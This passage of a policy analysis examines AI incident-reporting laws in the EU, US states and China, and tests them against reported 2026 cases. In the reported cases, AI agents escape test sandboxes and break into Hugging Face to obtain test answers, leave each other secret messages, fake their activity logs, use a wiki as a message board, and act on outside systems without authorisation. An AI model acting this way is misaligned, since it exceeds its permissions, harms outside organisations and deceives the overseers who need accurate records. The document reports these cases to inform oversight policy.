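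The act uses this definition for two duties. The duty in the European Commission's *Article 73* applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or medical devices. The provider must report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that affects people's collective interests in several member states.

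A provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which makes the short deadlines easier to meet. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 requires medical device makers and some firms that already have equivalent reporting duties to report under this act only infringements of fundamental rights.

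Some incident reports will go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, if a developer sold a high-risk hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would receive the incident reports.

### Which European duties apply now

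In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which makes it less clear when incident reporting starts for high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists serious-incident reporting as in force from 2 August 2026. But ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the Omnibus postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Those sections apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, such as machinery and toys.

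Article 111, as set out in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also generally exempts systems already on sale before those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Article 73 is therefore formally in force, but it seems to bind almost nobody before December 2027.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

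Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets one for each kind of incident. Developers that sign the code agree to send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the law, but they may choose another way.

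The code therefore treats stolen weights as reportable even if nobody has been injured. The act is less clear, because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding, so a developer could argue in court that a break-in with none of the four listed outcomes was not reportable. Article 3(49) also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a model that misbehaves before anyone has built a product with it.

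The Commission was required to issue separate guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft the following month, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), which excludes incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. It asked for comments by 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). The act requires the Commission to assess this guidance regularly. That could clarify what "serious" means over time, but the Commission can't use guidance to add near misses to Article 3(49).

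### Washington and Beijing

According to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws cover some incidents because of their consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state breach laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. An agent's escape from its test environment could fall outside all of these rules if it did not expose data or affect investors.

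Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill this gap. One bill would require developers to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would let the secretary of commerce demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions, which might reveal incidents without requiring companies to report each one. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such escapes.

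The White House acted first when its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The demand can pressure developers that want good relations with the government, but it is not a statute with a defined trigger and a penalty.

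The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. Their main category, as Hoefer explains, is the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent does something significant that it wasn't told to do and that undermines its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The definition excludes events caused mainly by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads.

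The guidance also covers control near misses, which are events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. Developers can share both kinds of event with the three agencies. The guidance has much broader harm criteria than the state laws but applies to a much narrower range of stages in a system's development and use. It would not cover the deletion by the hospital's agent, which was already in ordinary use, but it would cover a similar deletion during a test if the agent had ignored its operator's controls.

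Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. A developer can avoid that danger by not filing a report when reporting is voluntary, so broad criteria alone may not bring in many voluntary reports.

China also requires some reports before harm occurs, but mostly about content. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, as adopted in 2023, require providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. The measures set no minimum level of harm. Separate cybersecurity rules, in effect since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report larger incidents and give operators of critical infrastructure one hour.

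Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using information available at the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Which laws plan to widen

| Rule | Realised or potential harm | Severity | Systems and stage | Aggregation | Clock | Route to widening |
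|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Realised, except for deception | One injury, more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion, depending on the clause | Models above 10^26 operations, including internal use | No | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Yearly review of who is covered, otherwise new legislation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same, if the model has a link to New York | No | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours | Office can write rules, yearly recommendations from 2028 |
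| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | No | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours | Yearly recommendations by 2029 |
| EU Article 73 | Realised | One death, any rights infringement, or other serious harm | High-risk systems on the market | No general rule, but widespread infringements have a shorter clock | 2, 10 or 15 days | Guidance can clarify terms, but legislation must add new ones |
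| EU Article 55 | Realised, though guidance adds cybersecurity breaches | Same as Article 73 | Most powerful general-purpose models, unclear before release | No general rule | No undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | Changes to the code and guidance, otherwise legislation |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Both | "Significant" uninstructed actions, or a risk of them | Advanced agents in training and evaluation | Agencies can compare reports | Task force separately demands immediate disclosure | Reporting process still being designed in October 2026 |
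| China's Interim Measures | Harm not required | Illegality of the content or use | Generative AI services for the public | No general rule | Promptly | Agencies can amend their own rules |

None of the enacted American or European laws has a timetable for adding less severe events or near misses. The preamble of California's SB 53 does say that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law's yearly review reflects this concern, since it deals with the companies and models the law covers. The state therefore planned for more developers to report the same four kinds of incident.

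Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency and building evidence for future regulation. That description fits the safety frameworks and quarterly risk summaries better than the incident reports, because developers must produce the frameworks and summaries even if nothing goes wrong.

The EU and Illinois both phase in their laws by date. In the EU, rules for general-purpose models came first, and rules for high-risk systems will follow in stages. In Illinois, incident reporting begins a year before the framework and audit requirements. But the reportable events stay the same throughout, so neither schedule starts with severe incidents and adds others later.

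New York's law is narrow because of a late compromise, but it is the only one of the three state laws that explicitly lets an office consider new reporting requirements without another vote. The office will have to decide how far that power extends, and its first report with recommendations isn't due until 2028.

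## How the AI triggers fared in the incidents of 2026

California's reporting duty had been in force for about six months when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. By the end of November, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had acted on outside systems without permission. Fischer and Presta concluded that none of these breakouts clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

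### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without a human telling them to.

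About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face contacted it several weeks later.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had already explained in July why it might not. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that did not occur. That leaves the clause on deceiving the developer, which has three elements:

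- **Deception:** the public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **No test for deception:** the attack arguably meets this element, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their honesty.
- **A materially increased catastrophic risk:** this is the hardest element to show, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

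The case for the first element became stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California had already given its answer by then. That answer may still be right, because the third element remains doubtful.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it. A report is supposed to start that investigation, but under SB 53 the developer may have to finish it first to find out whether it has to report.

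A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident that involves them. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving out the Hugging Face incident, in which the AI company's own agents were the attackers. A law could easily require AI companies to report attacks by their own agents without requiring them to report ordinary cyberattacks against them, such as criminals stealing customer records.

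California did eventually demand more information. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, published on 2 October. Bonta could investigate only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already gone public. That weakens one possible defence of narrow criteria, which is that the system should work this way, with few routine reports and a strong power to investigate.

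### Did European law require a notice?

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission then began investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that such requests had been sent but did not name the companies. The requests covered model security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the models' use.

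Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to send the notice. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in a Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which supports their conclusion about the Hugging Face incident.

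Fischer and Presta, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), think the act arguably didn't cover the attack. The attack didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, and the Commission's guidance isn't binding. They link to the Lawfare article in support, although its summary states the opposite about Hugging Face. Both articles still conclude that the act can't be relied on to cover the next case.

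Another objection is that the incident occurred during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think the act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, broadening the definition of a serious incident would not make the act apply to a model that escapes during a test.

This uncertainty affects which incidents OpenAI had to report. The company did not file a report about an episode in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry, or about another in which its agents used a German website as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. On Fischer and Presta's reading, OpenAI sent one notice that the act did not require. If the act covers any significant unauthorised use of outside systems, OpenAI may have been required to report both the RubyGems and German website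 episodes.

### Medicare, Gemini and the visa forms

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach in September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

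Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

Anthropic's case was the mildest. During tests in May and August, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form. When that version failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

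| Incident | Harm | How it came to light | Delay | Did a mandatory trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Breach of a company's systems, no injuries | Hugging Face announced it, then OpenAI took responsibility | Several weeks before OpenAI knew | Not in California, disputed in the EU |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Minor direct effects | OpenAI emailed the Australian government | One month after discovery | None clearly |
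| Gemini and three companies | Breaches of three companies' systems | Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked | Nearly two months | None clearly |
| Anthropic model and the visa forms | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | Anthropic reported it | Up to five months after the first submission | None clearly |

The delays came at different stages. OpenAI took several weeks to learn about the Hugging Face incident, then at most a few days to announce its role. In the Medicare case, the delay came after OpenAI knew about the breach, while it kept investigating. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have shortened only the Medicare delay. Anthropic was also slow to detect an incident. One of its models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. It told the police in early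 October.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators. None had become public through a compulsory report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the state had received no reports, it couldn't tell whether companies were ignoring the law or had no incidents they were required to report.

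### A lower number would not have been enough

Two of the four categories in SB 53, stolen weights and loss of control, require only one injury. The Hugging Face incident fell outside both, but not because of the threshold that critics can easily attack, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but it would have had nothing to report under the loss-of-control clause because nobody was hurt.

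A law can be strict about how severe an event must be and lenient about whether the harm must already have happened, or the reverse. For example, it could require a report whenever an event *could* have killed 50 people, even if it harmed nobody, or whenever a model injures anyone, however slightly.

California's legislators added at least some of the realised-harm requirements late, to answer opponents of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing two weeks before the governor signed the bill, lists among the concessions a narrowing of certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". These categories probably include the clauses on model weights and loss of control, since both now require death or bodily injury. If the loss-of-control clause had applied without an injury, the dispute over Hugging Face would have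 been about whether OpenAI lost control, which is a much better question for a regulator.

New York's legislature removed a similar provision, which would also have covered models that escaped or acted without a user's request. A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that reportable events "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm" (*California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*).

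Three alternative triggers show what each change would have achieved in 2026.

Suppose first that the law had still required actual harm but lowered the threshold to $100,000 in losses. The Hugging Face breach might have qualified once someone had added up its cost, which could take weeks. The visa forms almost certainly would not have qualified, and the Medicare breach probably would not have either.

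If the law had instead kept the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion but counted harm that could plausibly have occurred, OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers were never going to cause a disaster. A regulator could reply that the same agents might have attacked a hospital. Both would be guessing, and a developer that is the first to judge what could have happened will usually decide it has nothing to report.

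A third trigger could name the event: "an agent acts on an outside organisation's system without authorisation." That would cover all four cases in the table, and nobody would have to estimate the harm. It would also cover some trivial mistakes. The visa applications did almost no damage, but a model that moves from a practice form to a live one could do the same with bank transfers, so the regulator would have good reason to want reports of such mistakes.

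Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

### The defence of a narrow law

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* appeared soon after Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so it shows what a supporter of the law expected before the incidents. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, preferred disclosure to technical rules or approval before release because disclosure leaves developers room to experiment and lets legislators respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

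It also warned that the quarterly summaries of developers' internal risk assessments could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides real risks. A wider incident trigger could make that worse if companies filled in forms that nobody analysed.

The foundation said the real test of the law would be the value of the information it produced. By that standard, the incident trigger has done badly so far. The Hugging Face incident was the kind of demonstrated risk that the foundation wanted legislators to learn from, but the law did not require a report about it. California may have learned something about the danger from the quarterly summaries, but they are confidential.

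As the foundation could point out, legislators learned about the attack anyway, at no cost to the state, and OpenAI's voluntary account was more detailed than SB 53 would have required. But a company can stop disclosing voluntarily, and OpenAI also chose what its outside investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, it limited METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

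Newsom's office defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the year's best-known incident.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI would broaden the criteria and also change what happens after a report. Its brief recommends:

1. requiring reports of near misses
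2. covering incidents that occur while developers train a model, test it or use it themselves
3. having outsiders investigate any incident or near miss that is serious enough
4. requiring more reliable ways to identify which agent did something, and whose it was
5. specifying what data developers must preserve
6. encouraging early, candid reports by testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report from some penalties
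7. requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, checking that they do so, and sharing the lessons across the industry.

Only the first two recommendations concern the trigger. The first would matter in both California and Europe. The second would probably make more difference in Europe, where the research exemption may exclude tests, because California's SB 53 already covers internal use in principle.

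The events of May provide the best argument for it. OpenAI's agents used the German website and RubyGems that month, before the attack on Hugging Face in June and July. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents left roughly 17,000 posts on the website, a wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers revealed this in September.

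If a law had required near-miss reports within 15 days, and OpenAI had recognised the wiki episode on 25 May, a regulator would have heard by 9 June that the company's agents were writing to outside websites without permission. It could have asked OpenAI to check its test environments or warned other developers.

The report alone might not have prevented the attack, just as the report on Davis-Besse did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI regulator might have had only a few weeks to act on it. It is also unclear when OpenAI understood what its agents had been doing, and a near-miss trigger only works if the developer recognises the near miss.

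GovAI's other recommendations deal with problems like these. Better identification would help in cases like RubyGems, where outside researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw and OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this. Rules on preserving data matter when agents have faked their own logs. An independent investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to accept a company's limits on what to examine, whereas METR and Redwood did.

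Safe harbours are harder to judge. They should make companies more willing to report, but a company that waited a month to tell a victim should not escape responsibility by filing a report. A sensible safe harbour would protect what a company writes in a report filed promptly, but leave the company liable for the harm itself.

Arnold and Llerena also want a wider trigger, because current reports take little effort. They would require short reports for many kinds of event and more demanding disclosures only for the narrow categories. They want reports to cover whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and failures of safeguards. This describes well what a regulator wants, but it is a poor trigger by itself because a developer would have to guess what the regulator already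 understands, and two developers could easily reach different answers.

### How many reports would a wider trigger bring?

OpenAI has published the only figures that allow even a rough estimate. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways, along with six reports from the previous six months. In some of these cases, agents made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission, or hid their mistakes. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

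If the 19 cases represent six months of activity, OpenAI would report 38 a year. Few other companies would have to report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that only a few models were thought to exceed SB 53's computing threshold, though other major developers would probably cross it soon. If the law covered eight developers and each reported as many cases as OpenAI, an agency would receive 304 reports a year.

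The hypothetical agency with five analysts has 7,500 hours a year and needs four hours to read each report. Reading all 304 reports would take 1,216 hours, or 16% of its time, which is far from an overload. By comparison, the NRC still received about 1,450 reports a year after it narrowed its criteria in 1992.

Follow-up would be more demanding. If the analysts spent another 40 hours on every report, they would need 13,376 hours in all, but they would have time to follow up only 157 of the 304. The agency would have to choose which reports to follow up or hire four more analysts. GovAI limits independent investigations to sufficiently serious events, which would keep this work manageable.

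| Assumption | Reports a year | Hours to read them | Share of five analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 cases in six months, eight developers | 304 | 1,216 | 16% |
| Ten cases in two months, eight developers | 480 | 1,920 | 26% |
| Ten times as many as in the first row | 3,040 | 12,160 | 162% |

The second row accounts for most of the 19 cases having happened in May or June. At least ten cases in two months would be a rate of 60 a year for each developer. The third row assumes that the published cases were only a tenth of the reportable ones. The analysts could then no longer read everything, but if they first skimmed each report for ten minutes, they could still read about 57% of them closely. Those would probably include most of the serious ones if the analysts sorted the reports reasonably well.

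These figures depend on what OpenAI chose to publish. The estimate could be too low, because OpenAI may have left out cases it considered minor, embarrassing or too sensitive. It could also be too high. Some of the 19, such as an agent making up data, might not be near misses under a law that covers only unauthorised actions on outside systems. OpenAI was also searching its past activity after a scandal, so the count may include a backlog that won't recur.

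OpenAI's own judgments of severity are not very reassuring. On 6 October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would disclose more incidents but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later, it published four more cases and rated two of them "critical". Altman may still have been right, since the Hugging Face incident may have been more severe than either. But OpenAI took months to discover or disclose those two, so its earlier count left out cases that it considers very serious.

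Outsiders were the first to reveal the Hugging Face attack, the wiki posts and the RubyGems episode, so OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. These three cases can't be used to estimate how much OpenAI left out, because they are cases outsiders happened to find, not a random sample.

Independent auditors could produce a better estimate. Suppose they searched a random selection of OpenAI's test records for the same kinds of event and found 12, four of which were among the company's 19 published cases. OpenAI would have published one-third of the events in the sample, which would suggest a total of about 57. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many in the next catch have marks. With only four matches, the estimate would be very uncertain, and it would miss events that left no trace in the records. But a legislator would still learn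 more about the likely workload from it than from OpenAI's count alone.

What counts as one event also matters. If a regulator had asked for a separate report on every agent, Hugging Face alone would have generated 700 reports. A single report on the failure the agents shared would have been much more useful.

The overload argument is therefore weak when applied to near misses at a few large developers. It depends on a volume of reports that nothing in the record of 2026 supports. Even if the volume were ten times higher than that record suggests, the right response would be a larger staff or better sorting rather than a trigger that excludes almost every report.

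### Reporting beyond the frontier developers

J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab want to widen a different part of the criteria. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), they respond to New York's RAISE Act, which applies to developers of models trained with a great deal of computing power. They argue that computing power is a poor way to identify dangerous agents, and that better criteria would consider how independently an agent acts, where people use it, and what tools it can control.

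The Reason Foundation raised part of the same problem, although it supports a narrow law. It estimated that AI training often becomes twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, if training a model takes 10^26 operations now, training an equivalent one four years later would take an eighth as many, well below the law's threshold.

Another difficulty is that developers of models anyone can download can't see how people use them, so a reporting duty that covers only developers will miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, including businesses that build agents and organisations that use them. In the invented case, that would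 finally give the hospital or its vendor a duty to report the 40,000 deleted appointments.

This kind of expansion could overwhelm an agency. Meta's Muse agent system, one of many such products, had more than four million users within weeks of its release in September. If one in a thousand had a reportable incident each year, Muse alone would lead to 4,000 reports. Reading them would take 16,000 hours, more than twice the time the five analysts have.

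Matias and Zhang recognise that reporting has to become less burdensome, and call for common standards on what to record and how to analyse incidents. Without such standards, thousands of small businesses would describe the same failure in different ways. They also warn that current training methods can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. An organisation that asks its own agent what went wrong may therefore unknowingly file a false report.

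## How to phase in and widen a reporting regime

A legislature that wants more information than SB 53 requires can mandate quick reports of the worst events and brief summaries, rather than full reports, of less serious ones, and let people volunteer anything else. It can also start with part of this system and write into the law how the rest will follow.

### Different rules for different events

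In *AI Incident Collection*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Frase and Dixon recommend more than one reporting trigger because regulators need data on both frequent small problems and rare severe ones. The same deadline and form would suit neither, so each trigger should have its own criteria, deadline and required content. Because severity need not be the only test, they would require a report of every AI incident involving law enforcement, however minor, but not of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on the stairs.

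*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends initially limiting mandatory reports to narrowly defined, high-severity events and using a voluntary channel for lesser harms, so that the agency can refine its procedures before the volume of reports grows. Stanford HAI's related brief, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), adds that governments can build such a system iteratively, without a large new agency or budget.

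The evidence cited for starting narrow is thin. One of the two sources cited for the danger of overly broad criteria is a report on the shortage of cybersecurity workers. The main precedent cited is Sentinel, the system the FDA uses to look for drug side effects, which covered few kinds of event at first. But the FDA finds those events by searching insurance claims and medical records, so it can add another kind without requiring any company to file a report.

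The two proposals are more similar than they appear, because Gailmard and colleagues' examples of high-severity incidents include security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", neither of which has to injure anyone. SB 53 is narrower than the initial criteria they recommend, because three of its clauses require actual harm.

A regime that combines the two proposals could look like this:

| Channel | Events | Deadline | Content | Example |
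|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate report | Severe harm, plus a short list of named events that need no harm | First notice in 72 hours, full report in 30 days | What happened, then why | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Quarterly summary | Near misses that could have caused severe harm | Every three months | Totals by type, amount of use, a short account of each event | An agent deletes a hospital's 40,000 appointments |
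| Voluntary channel | Anything else | None | Whatever the reporter knows | An engineer sees an agent testing the limits of its permissions |

The named events matter most in the early years, when there may be no disasters to report. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, that had four reporting triggers. Three of them required no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer to get around its controls, and loss of control. Unauthorised access is the easiest of the three to apply, because the developer only has to establish that it happened. "Loss of control" would need a definition as concrete as the aviation rule on taxiway landings.

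### A short notice first

For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that a company file a short report soon after discovery, which it can later amend with the results of its investigation. They call this a "phased reporting mandate", but it only spreads out the paperwork for one event, whereas phased scoping changes which events a company must report.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that some deadlines assume a company has already found the cause, which leads to premature and unreliable reports. A two-stage report deals with this objection, because the first notice needs only the date, the model, what it did and whether it is still doing it. OpenAI could have sent the Australian government those details about the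 Medicare portal while it kept investigating.

Two-stage reporting would also help with SB 53's clause on deception, because a developer may not be able to tell whether the clause applies until it has studied the logs. The law could require a notice as soon as the developer reasonably suspects deception, and let it withdraw the notice if it concludes from the logs that there was none. The agency would have more documents to process, since many events would generate two.

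### Summaries and volunteers

California could collect near-miss reports through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers already file their periodic risk summaries. Legislators would only have to require that the summaries include near misses.

A near-miss reporting rule would need careful wording, as the EU's voluntary code shows. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a developer that signs the code has to assess the significance of a near miss only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event has materially undermined its justification for the model's systemic risk. Even then, the AI Office would first learn of the near miss from a revised safety document, not an incident report. Requiring a count of named events would leave the developer much less to decide.

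The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses that fall below a reporting threshold are generally better shared voluntarily, and it warns that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it says this has already led to concrete safety improvements. But the Forum has so far piloted this sharing only among its members, so a regulator can't rely on it. The Forum published its advice on 12 May 2026. That same month, OpenAI's agents were using a German wiki as a message board, which was revealed by outside researchers, not OpenAI.

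A voluntary channel is still useful for events that no rule anticipates. Reporters need to know that they won't be punished, so India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database with no threat of penalties. Reporters also need to see results. Some railway companies left the American close-call scheme because they thought it was ineffective.

Few users will write to a government agency. Wei and Heim cite a European poll on faulty products in which consumers took the problem to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26%, and a government agency only 10%. The agency should therefore also ask businesses that sell AI products to pass on serious complaints.

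### Who can widen the criteria, and who can block it

A law can provide for widening in at least five ways, each of which lets somebody block it: a scheduled review, a power to amend the criteria, a link to the agency's capacity, a pilot, or an expiry date.

A **scheduled review** is the weakest option if it only produces advice, as California's yearly review of who is covered does. The first review considers only comments received before 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. That deadline fell six weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems.

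In September, Rob Reich of Stanford and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the department recommendations for carrying out the act, in a paper that Stanford HAI published. The department can't add reportable events, even if its advisers recommend it.

Reich was also one of four experts who advised on a broader set of proposals that Governor Newsom released on 18 November. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends expanding incident reporting, less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect. A state can therefore reconsider a narrow law quickly, though California did so only after dozens of incidents and a special executive order. The proposals are only advice until the legislature passes a bill and the next governor signs it. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety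 Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

A **delegated power to amend** avoids the need for a new vote. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the legal think tank's comments on the draft of the California study, says that quick, regular and easy updating should be a core consideration in designing thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53, described in one California Assembly analysis, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. In the version described in a later Assembly analysis, that power was gone, and the Department of Technology could only offer the legislature guidance.

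Delegation gives the veto to the agency's leaders, the politicians who appoint them, and companies willing to challenge a rule in court. The agency's rulemaking can also stall. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The law could limit the damage from delay by including a basic definition that applies until the agency finishes its own.

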